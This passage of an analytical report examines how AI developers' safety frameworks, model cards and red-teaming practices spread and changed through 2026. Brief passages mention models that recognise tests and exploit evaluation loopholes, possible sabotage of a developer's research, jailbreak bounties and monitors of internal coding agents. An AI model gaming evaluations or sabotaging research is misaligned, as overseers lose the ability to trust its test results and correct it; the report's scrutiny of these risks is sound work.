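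The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing those consequences could make the company's assessments more honest, but it also makes them matter less.

Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning but worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been an obvious breach. A report that admits the risk is too high and then justifies the release will attract less attention. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying its most capable models. If competition is the real obstacle, they argue, the company should push harder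 for regulation.

Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought its pause commitment was binding, even though it had an escape clause, and the company had done little to correct that impression.

The policy seems to have constrained Anthropic while the required safeguards were manageable, and the company changed it before it required safeguards that might not have been. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". In its favour, it explained the change at length, kept its existing safeguards and publishes a marked-up copy of each revision. But it issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and five more between February and July 2026. Such frequent revision makes it harder for an employee or critic to hold the company to any one version.

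### Four weakened pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute bases its index on 37 indicators in six areas. It gathers public evidence and sends companies a survey, which five of the nine answered for the July 2026 edition. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in the areas they know best. They choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the index averages their grades.

For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The four companies without a framework received a D− or an F. The order resembles Stelling and colleagues' ranking, but the two assessments are not independent, because the index uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI.

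The dates support only part of one reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, OpenAI added the clause that lets it adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI therefore cannot have been following Anthropic's 2026 revision, although it may have read the weaker escape clause that Anthropic adopted in October 2024.

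The other two changes are harder to date. The index says that Google DeepMind effectively voided earlier pause commitments, but does not name the version. In its December 2025 analysis, METR still credited the company with conditions for halting both development and release. The change may therefore have come with version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, unless METR and the index's reviewers read the same clauses differently. In its earlier framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. The weakening that reviewers noticed most likely came with the replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026.

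If those dates are right, Meta moved six weeks after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind moved just over seven weeks after Anthropic. A company could copy the removal of a promise in that time, since deleting a sentence takes less work than building a safeguard. But both companies issued whole new versions, which they had probably begun drafting before February. They also faced the same competitors, political climate and approaching legal deadlines as Anthropic.

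The companies also made different changes. Anthropic removed a commitment and explained why, while OpenAI kept its general rule and added an exception, which suggests that they decided separately. The case for imitation would be stronger if Meta's or Google DeepMind's new text repeated Anthropic's arguments, or if former employees described a debate about Anthropic's example.

All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if the risk stayed above the threshold. This shared public promise evidently did not prevent the retreat, and no signatory could make another keep it.

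### Risk reports and roadmaps

Anthropic added two new practices in version 3.0 that could also have spread. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. The report explains the dangers, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its progress towards them.

Williams and Freund hoped that other developers would adopt both, and noted in early 2026 that no other leading company explained its decisions in such a structured way. The July edition of the index describes nothing equivalent at the other four companies with frameworks. OpenAI compiles reports on its models' abilities and safeguards for its internal advisory group. Developers may also be giving similar information to governments, since California's law and the European code require reports on catastrophic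 risk.

Five months is a short time to copy a demanding practice, so this is weak evidence that risk reports will not spread. Still, as Williams and Freund had feared, three other leading developers have weakened a pause pledge and none is known to have adopted the transparency measures that Anthropic offered in exchange.

Anthropic's roadmap has produced at least one concrete result. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so the result is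 better evidence that the company did the work than of how well the classifiers would resist a determined attacker.

### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Zinner reports that it had earlier warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company called its judgement that the model had not met the threshold "uncertain". The warning is compatible with that judgement because it concerned the direction of the company's research, not a single model.

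METR had already reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and argued that it understated the acceleration of AI R&D. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November and based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

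Anthropic's declaration came five days later, but its earlier warning to investors suggests that it was already close to that conclusion. METR's criticism supports the case for risk reports, since a company that publishes its reasoning gives others something specific to dispute. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

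Before version 3.0, Anthropic had a lower threshold, which was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Reaching it would have obliged the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under the new policy, the threshold is a much faster acceleration. Meeting it commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant roadmap goals, including better security, monitoring of its internal AI development and systematic checks on how its models behave, but does not require the company to stop. The policy only recommends that the industry make a strong argument about the risk.

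The most visible steps came on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would also not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

These steps may have had little to do with the threshold. Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies needed to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. OpenAI delayed its own training that month after a security failure, without any such declaration.

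Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants to make law, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. The waiting periods would then total 84 days, and the effective delay would be shorter if older models continued the research in the meantime.

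Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and he hopes to formalise it later. Anthropic's policy at the start of December was still version 3.4, which dates from July and so does not include the wait.

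## How model cards spread and what they contain

Model cards are older and far more common than frontier safety frameworks. Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed them in 2018, and by 2025 developers had attached more than 1.2 million cards to models on one website. Most of those cards give little or no information about risk. Leading developers, however, have expanded theirs into reports as long as a short book.

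### From two pages to thirty thousand words

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. The proposal was a response to failures discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Commercial face-recognition software, for example, made more errors on darker-skinned women, but buyers could not have learned this from the documentation.

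"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people and combinations of groups. Its argument for combinations draws on a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court saw no discrimination against Black women because the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

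Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections for a model card, including intended uses, test data, results and ethical considerations. They accepted that a company might be unable to describe its training data and said it need not reveal proprietary methods. Their two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments.

A smile detector has an obvious use, so a buyer mainly needs to know whether it works on the people in question. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the most serious questions are what a malicious user could do with it and what it might do on its own. Leading developers have therefore added tests for dangerous abilities, descriptions of safeguards and red-teaming results to their cards. They call the longer document a system card or a model card, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two names overlap in practice.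 Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers the software around it, such as filters.

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards gathered in September 2026. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or some 60 pages, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. Developers differ in whether they concentrate on capability scores, safety tests or the reasons for a release, and they report anywhere from a handful of numerical results to dozens. Scores on the same test often cannot be compared, because companies may have used different versions of it or given their models different tools.

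### More cards, but less about risk

Most of the million or so short cards are on Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing models. The site does not require a card, but *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) reports that in 2022 the site offered developers a guidebook, templates and a tool for creating cards.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted the site's cards as of October 2022. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) did the same for July 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has the latest count.

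| Date of count | Models | Models with a card | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 32,111 | 42.8% |
| July 2024 | 765,973 | 461,181 | 60.2% |
| 2025 | about 1,860,000 | 1,247,149 | 67.0% |

Liang and colleagues also found that developers usually filled in the section on training, but few filled in the sections on limitations or evaluation. The cards of the most downloaded models were much more complete.

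| Section | All cards, 2022 | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Model-building software wrote about 85 per cent of the few model card sections on environmental impact. Filling in a section this way takes little effort and works for figures that software can calculate, such as carbon emissions, but software cannot so easily work out how a model might harm somebody.

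Findings about what model cards contain depend on which cards researchers examine. More than 90 per cent of the 100 cards studied for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gave evaluation metrics, but only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces its answers. Developers in a design study for *RiskRAG* (2025) said they concentrated on technical matters and often overlooked the risk sections.

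By July 2024, 64,116 cards had a section on risks, limitations or something similar. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the site's default text, which only asks for the information. Only 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of all cards, had a section that described any risk, compared with at least 13 per cent in 2022. The number of cards describing a risk had roughly doubled, but the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold. Many of the descriptions were copies, and Rao and colleagues were left with 2,672 texts after removing exact duplicates.

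Many developers on Hugging Face adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Laufer and colleagues traced which models were adapted from which and found that the original model's card was, on average, about twice as long as the adapted model's. About 30 per cent of adapted models had a card containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Models also come with short machine-readable descriptions. The descriptions of two models adapted from the same original tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the original's. If developers had copied the original's description and made random changes, each copy should have stayed closer to the original than to the other copy. The result fits cultural attraction theory, in which people rebuild a practice and tend to change it in the same direction. The software that developers use to adapt models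 probably causes some of the shared changes, since it also generates text for the model cards.

### Do detailed cards bring more downloads?

Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to gain from publishing cards, because a card helps users choose the right model. In October 2022, 42.8 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had cards, and these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The average model with a card therefore had almost 13 times as many downloads as the average model without one. But developers have more reason to document a popular model, so this difference doesn't show that cards attract users.

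Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether detailed model cards affect downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The cards took about 40 minutes each to write and averaged almost 600 words. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

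Downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 48 per cent) for the 16 models that received their cards in the week of 14 November 2022. Downloads rose by 2.2 per cent for the 26 models that had received theirs a week earlier, slightly less than in the comparison group. The average increase across all 42 models was about 12 per cent.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect among the 26 models. But the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain the difference. The experiment is better evidence that a good card can help than that it usually does. Even the upper end of the interval, 48 per cent, is far smaller than the thirteenfold difference between models with and without cards.

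The experiment also can't show which part of a card mattered, because the researchers added whole cards. Clear instructions may attract users, while a frank account of a model's faults may deter some. If so, developers who copied whatever seemed to raise downloads would write better instructions and leave the limitations section blank.

### Templates and imitation on Hugging Face

A template can produce the same pattern as conformity. If a site offers every developer the same form and software fills in part of it, most models will have similar cards even if no developer has looked at anyone else's.

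Simple conformity does not fit the counts well. Most models still had no card in October 2022, so conformist copying should have made cards rarer. Instead, about 62 per cent of the models added between then and July 2024 had a card, as did about 72 per cent of those added between July 2024 and the 2025 count. These figures ignore deleted models and cards that developers added later. Conformity could still explain the spread if developers look mainly at popular models, because models with cards received nine in ten downloads. Researchers could test this by comparing uploads made with software that writes a card automatically and uploads that developers prepare by hand.

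The share of model cards with sections on limitations and evaluation fell during the period Liang and colleagues studied, and Rao and colleagues found even less about risk two years later. Prestige bias should have had the opposite effect, because the cards of the best-known models discuss limitations and evaluations far more often. But many casual users joined the site in those years, so serious developers may have copied the best cards without raising the average.

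The duplicated risk sections are not good evidence of prestige bias either. Rao and colleagues suspect that many developers reuse the risk section of the model they adapted. Those developers may have chosen the model for its price or its abilities and kept the text that came with it. The warnings may also be wrong for the new version, because further training can change how a model behaves.

### How much leading developers disclose

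*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The index counts anything a company publishes or submits to the researchers, not only its model cards. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

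Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, since Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, even though both submitted reports. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

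IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one. This motive is closer to avoiding blame than to any of the three transmission biases, although conformity could also keep companies near the middle. If the large developers had been copying the top scorer, their scores should have moved towards IBM's. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do.

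Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and a good deal more. The overlap could come from copying, or from the two companies selling similar products and hiring from the same pool of people. Anthropic's adoption of the name "system card" is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI used the name for its report on GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic called its report on Claude 3 a model card a year later, but had switched to "system card" by the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. It may have followed a well-known competitor's example or found the name more accurate.

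Leading developers fill in the parts of a card that help sell a model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all report results on capability benchmarks, but few report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as fairness and safety. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked companies' White House commitments. Payoff bias could produce this pattern if developers saw competitors win customers with high scores, but marketing departments could also choose to report this way without copying anyone.

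Some companies that have not published a safety framework still publish model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral. The most likely reason is that a card is partly a user manual, so it helps a developer attract customers even if nobody expects the developer to discuss catastrophic risks.

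### Late, thin and missing cards

When a developer publishes a model card after releasing the model, early users don't have the card's information, and outsiders have no sign that the tests influenced the decision to release. Wan and colleagues' indicators therefore include whether a company published its test results at the same time as the model.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said it had not published the card at first because the release was experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies treated the card as required only for certain kinds of release, and they decided for themselves which releases counted. Their explanations have some merit, since a weaker model may add little danger, but the public was already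 using both models.

xAI was slow to publish detailed cards. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI's score of 14 on the transparency index may therefore be out of date, because the researchers assessed Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

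Even a long model card can lack information the developer led readers to expect. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI said in it that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6, released in June; GPT-5.6 itself, released in July; and GPT-6 Astra, released in September with a system card of about 28,000 words.

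OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. This defence may be reasonable for cyber offence, where OpenAI published a "critical" rating for Astra. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. The card does not show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately.

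Developers may increasingly send such information to governments or other companies without publishing it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, describes a shift towards private disclosure and uneven progress in public reporting. A shorter public card gives customers and independent researchers less information, but it does not prove that the developer tests less.

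### Unfavourable results and outside checks

In November 2026, OpenAI published a card for a classifier that helps investigators and websites find images of child sexual abuse. The card is much closer to the original idea than a typical system card. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught only about 61 per cent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for the other racial groups reported. This means it missed images tagged as Black between two and a half and four times as often. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the 2018 proposal, co-wrote the paper.

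A company that wanted only to look transparent could have published the overall detection rate and left out the breakdown. Publishing the unfavourable result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI adopted the practice in substance, much as an act that requires sacrifice is better evidence of a belief than a statement. The breakdown also identifies a specific fault that OpenAI and the organisations that supply its data can correct.

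Outsiders will find the result hard to check because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI tested the classifier on restricted data through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and only another organisation with lawful access could repeat the test.

Claims about leading general-purpose models are often hard to check too. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their tests in too little detail for others to repeat them, and only some let outsiders assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

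Some developers report weaknesses in their own evidence. Campsie and colleagues note Anthropic's disclosure that its models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that this reduces confidence that the models would behave the same way in ordinary use. The disclosure is useful even though it makes the rest of the card less reassuring.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that other makers of child-safety classifiers do not publish model cards, and that companies fear criticism and legal liability. Payoff bias could add to this reluctance if critics attack OpenAI for the racial disparity and ignore companies that disclose nothing, since competitors will learn that it is safer not to disclose. But if buyers start to ask the other companies for the same figures, more companies could follow OpenAI in publishing model cards.

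### Whether a thin card is better than none

Even a model card with little in it lets readers see what is missing. The Midas Project could identify the missing risk tiers because OpenAI had published both a promise to include them and the system cards where they should have appeared.

Economists have a theoretical reason to expect such gaps to close. Suppose four companies sell classifiers that catch 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of harmful images, and none publishes its figure. Buyers who know only the range will expect 75 per cent from each, so the two best companies gain by publishing. Buyers then expect 65 per cent from the remaining two, so the company at 70 gains by publishing as well. Only the worst company still withholds its figure, and buyers can guess that it is the lowest.

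This reasoning holds only if buyers notice a blank section and assume the worst. On Hugging Face, developers left the default text in the risk section of more than 50,000 cards, yet the share of models with a card kept rising. Readers have little reason to suspect these developers of hiding a bad result, since most of them probably never ran a test. A blank section is more likely to matter if a large customer refuses to buy without the information or a regulator can fine the company for leaving it out.

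A model card with little information can also do harm if people treat its existence as a sign that the developer was careful. A customer who requires a model card from every supplier but never reads them rewards a blank template as much as a thorough report.

The move to long system cards has made omissions harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues proposed standard headings and a maximum of two pages, so a reader could quickly see that a section was missing. Leading developers now choose their own headings and tests, and a reader may have to search 30,000 words to confirm that a particular result is missing.

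## How red-teaming spread and what it consists of

Red-teaming is one of the main ways to find the faults reported in system cards. The term has spread more widely than any single method. Developers have used it for an online worker's half-hour with a chatbot and for months of work by specialists. In mid-2026, only four of nine leading developers disclosed that outsiders had tested their main model before release.

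### From war games to chatbots

In the 1960s, the US military called the people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave a "red team", while a blue team represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term from there into computer security, where it meant thinking like an adversary to map a system's weak points. Security specialists distinguished this from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Some also warned against treating red-teaming as an audit, because people might then share less about possible weaknesses.

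Researchers were deliberately provoking chatbots by 2020, when Jing Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to get harmful answers from them. In 2022, DeepMind published an exercise in which language models wrote the test questions for its model Gopher, and Anthropic published one that relied on crowdworkers. Both companies were looking for harmful answers in general rather than modelling a particular enemy.

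Red-teaming became much better known in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft brought in experts to probe GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and members of the public attacked models from several developers at the hacker conference DEF CON. The organisers announced the DEF CON event as the largest public red-teaming of generative AI so far.

Governments took up the word too. Companies included red-teaming in their commitments to the White House that July, and an executive order in October used the term eight times. The order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Those flaws could include discriminatory answers, unforeseen behaviour or potential for misuse. The definition left open who should do the testing, for how long, and what a developer had to do about the results. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for advice on carrying out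 the order, even companies with experience of red-teaming wanted clearer guidance. Google complained that people often used the word as a "catch-all".

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the word still appears in other rules. The European Union's Code of Practice, for example, lists red-teaming among the methods a developer can use to evaluate a model.

### Six exercises under one name

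Feffer and colleagues searched public reports and news stories for red-teaming exercises and compared six of them.

| Model | Who tested it | Time | Examples of faults published by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Language models | Not reported | Some |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 30 to 50 minutes per task | All 38,961 attacks |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Experts | Not reported | None |
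| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Experts | Six to seven months | Some |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Experts | Six to seven months | None |
| Several models (DEF CON) | Conference visitors | One task of 30 to 50 minutes | None |

The exercises also differed in their aims. Anthropic's experts looked for risks to national security in Claude 2, while most of the other exercises had a broad target such as "harmful" behaviour. OpenAI and Microsoft tested in several rounds and used early results to decide where to look next. Some of Microsoft's early work resembled open-ended experimentation, meant to find out what the underlying model could do, more than an attack.

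The results of red-teaming depended on who did the testing. Crowdworkers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. Experts had more time, and some could use versions of a model without safety guardrails. Language models can produce large numbers of test questions, but the software that judged the answers was trained on existing collections of offensive text, so it recognised only certain kinds of offence.

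None of the six reports gave the full cost of the exercise. That is a pity, because outside organisations need this figure to work out whether they could afford a similar test, and publishing it would help attackers much less than publishing an example of a successful attack.

### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues object to offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about a model, but they don't think red-teaming itself is security theater. They accept that companies may do good work in private, and in all six cases red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But each exercise covered only some risks, and no common standard required developers to report which risks they had left out or whether they had fixed the problems they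 found.

All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. This doesn't strongly suggest that the exercises were for show, because the models of 2022 and 2023 were far less capable than today's, and the purpose of looking for faults is to fix them before release. The more serious complaint is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a fix had worked.

Fixes could also be slow. After one group of researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI made changes only after the paper came out.

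Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. The reviewers think the first kind of harm gets too much attention. But they include bomb-making instructions in that category, and many developers would not, so the imbalance depends partly on how one sorts the papers.

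Companies and campaigners disagreed most about the role of outside testers. In its comments to the standards institute, Google wanted external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while civil society groups such as Mozilla wanted independent testers involved routinely. Google also argued that developers need not publish most of the faults found. Its model was ordinary computer security, where a company gets time to repair a flaw before anyone announces it. That is a good reason to delay publishing the details of an attack, but a poor reason never to disclose that a fault existed, since customers could then not find out how often testing fails.

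### Who tests the leading models now

The Future of Life Institute asked developers about outside testing for its July 2026 index. The index uses evidence up to 3 June, and developers have since released successors to several of the models.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest access for one tester | Deepest access to the model | Finished before broad use inside the company? |
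|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 7 | Two to three weeks | Version without safety training or filters | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 | Not stated | Version without safety training or filters | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | Two to three weeks | Safety filters switched off | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | Not stated | Unreleased version with its reasoning visible | Not stated |

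Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests. xAI's system card did not specify any, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Chinese rules require security assessments before a public release, so the Chinese models had probably undergone some testing, but no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most severe risks.

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", while one reviewer thought Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". The number of testers is a poor guide to how thorough the testing was. Anthropic's one named tester was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It examined Claude for hacking ability and for signs that it might act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI showed the institute prototype safeguards and unpublished details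 of the systems that monitor users' requests. Such access helps testers find weaknesses they might otherwise miss in the time available.

Two or three weeks is much shorter than the six or seven months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-4 figure covers the whole exercise and the newer one covers only the longest continuous access a single outside tester had. Even so, three weeks is little time to understand a model that can work alone for long periods.

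Few of the testers were fully independent. Google DeepMind pays its testers, and OpenAI offers to, though some decline. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. Meta's list of testers includes Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in 2025. Testers for OpenAI and Anthropic can publish findings from pre-release tests only after the company has reviewed them, while Google DeepMind writes its own summary. Review does not necessarily distort a report. METR, for instance, said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone after one such review by OpenAI, but readers have to take the tester's word for this.

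None of the nine developers disclosed an independent review of its own internal tests. The law requires little more so far. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report how much outside evaluators took part, so a company could presumably comply by reporting that none did. The European code goes further and calls for independent evaluators unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has tried and failed to find any.

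Testing can continue after release through bug bounties, which also vary. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many harmful biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar one in the spring of 2026. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. xAI's bounty covers ordinary security flaws but excludes the model's behaviour.

### Whether a finding changed a release

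The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos model. In tests that the company described in April 2026, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, such abilities crossed thresholds that companies themselves thought too consequential for an unrestricted release. These specific and alarming results came before the limited release, although limiting a release can also have commercial motives.

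In a less dramatic example, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before adding safeguards, and released the model after judging that the safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta made this judgement itself and based it on many kinds of test, so outsiders can't tell how much the red-teaming contributed.

The Mythos tests are also red-teaming only in a broad sense. The testers wanted to know what the model could do to other people's software, whereas a jailbreak exercise tries to defeat the model's own safeguards. The index's summary of the tests on Claude Opus 4.7 even lists a fixed set of 1,507 tasks under "frontier red teaming", though most specialists would call that a benchmark.

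The timing of a test limits what its findings can change. OpenAI's outside testers finished after many of its staff had started using GPT-5.5, so their results could still affect the public release but came too late to affect the decision to use the model internally. That matters for risks that can arise during internal use, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with another model that reads their full reasoning and actions. This may catch such behaviour, but it doesn't replace knowing about it before staff use the model.

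Developers can also make small changes to a model after its last test. Google DeepMind told the institute that it made "very minor" adjustments to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety evaluations. The adjustments may well have been harmless, but the released model differed slightly from the one that the testers evaluated.

### What each bias could explain

Conformity is a plausible explanation for the later spread of the term "red-teaming". Once most developers used it to describe their tests, a company that called the same work "adversarial evaluation" might have seemed to be leaving something out. It could adopt the majority's term without changing its tests. The term's use in government documents is a simpler explanation, because a company that has promised the White House red-teaming has every reason to call its tests that. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking for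 developers that renamed an existing test without having made such a promise.

Conformity explains outside testing much less well. Four of nine developers disclose it, so conformist copying of moderate strength (D = 0.5) would slightly reduce the expected share, from 44 to 43 per cent. But if American companies mainly watch one another, conformity would push xAI to use outside testers, since the other four American companies in the index already do.

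Prestige might influence whom developers hire. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked for three of the four developers, and SecureBio, Irregular and the UK institute each worked for two. But the other ten of the fourteen organisations named worked for only one developer each, which we would not expect if every developer wanted the same prestigious testers. The overlap may be better explained by how few organisations can do this work. METR, for example, did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. A case for prestige would need evidence that developers hired a tester after a company they respected had done so, and passed over others who were equally able.

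Shared testers can also spread methods, much as shared advisers can spread wording. If Apollo improves a test while working for one company, it can use the improved version at the next.

Payoff bias should be weak in the spread of red-teaming. The payoff is finding a fault in time, and confidentiality agreements often prevent competitors from learning about such faults. Competitors can see that the model was released and that reviewers praised the developer for its outside testing. To copy that success, they would name more testers, whether or not those testers had the time and access to find anything. Published attacks on finished products, such as FAR.AI's, give competitors a better reason to copy the defences that withstood them.

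### Faults to fix, and limits on where to look

Red-teaming is probably harder to adopt in form alone than a safety framework. A framework can sit unread, but a capable tester who attacks a model will probably find a fault, even if the company ordered the test for show. Staff then know about the fault, which makes ignoring it riskier for the company if someone is later harmed. The White House commitments also support this view, since far fewer of the September 2023 signatories documented internal red-teaming than joined a forum for sharing information.

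The developer usually decides where the testers look and for how long, which can limit what they find. Suppose a tester has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular fault in a day. One tester working for two days has about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, while five testers working for three working weeks have a 98 per cent chance. If the developer's instructions exclude the subject, the chance is zero in both cases.

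There can be good reasons for a narrow scope, since nobody can test everything and a team with no instructions may end up testing whatever is easiest, as the crowdworkers did. Internal teams may also hesitate to recommend blocking their own employer's product. Outsiders may be more willing to, but they usually have no power to block the product themselves.

A clean red-teaming result is becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability even in a well-resourced and honest exercise. This affects tests of how a model tends to behave more than attacks on its safeguards, because a successful jailbreak reveals a fault whether or not the model detected the test.

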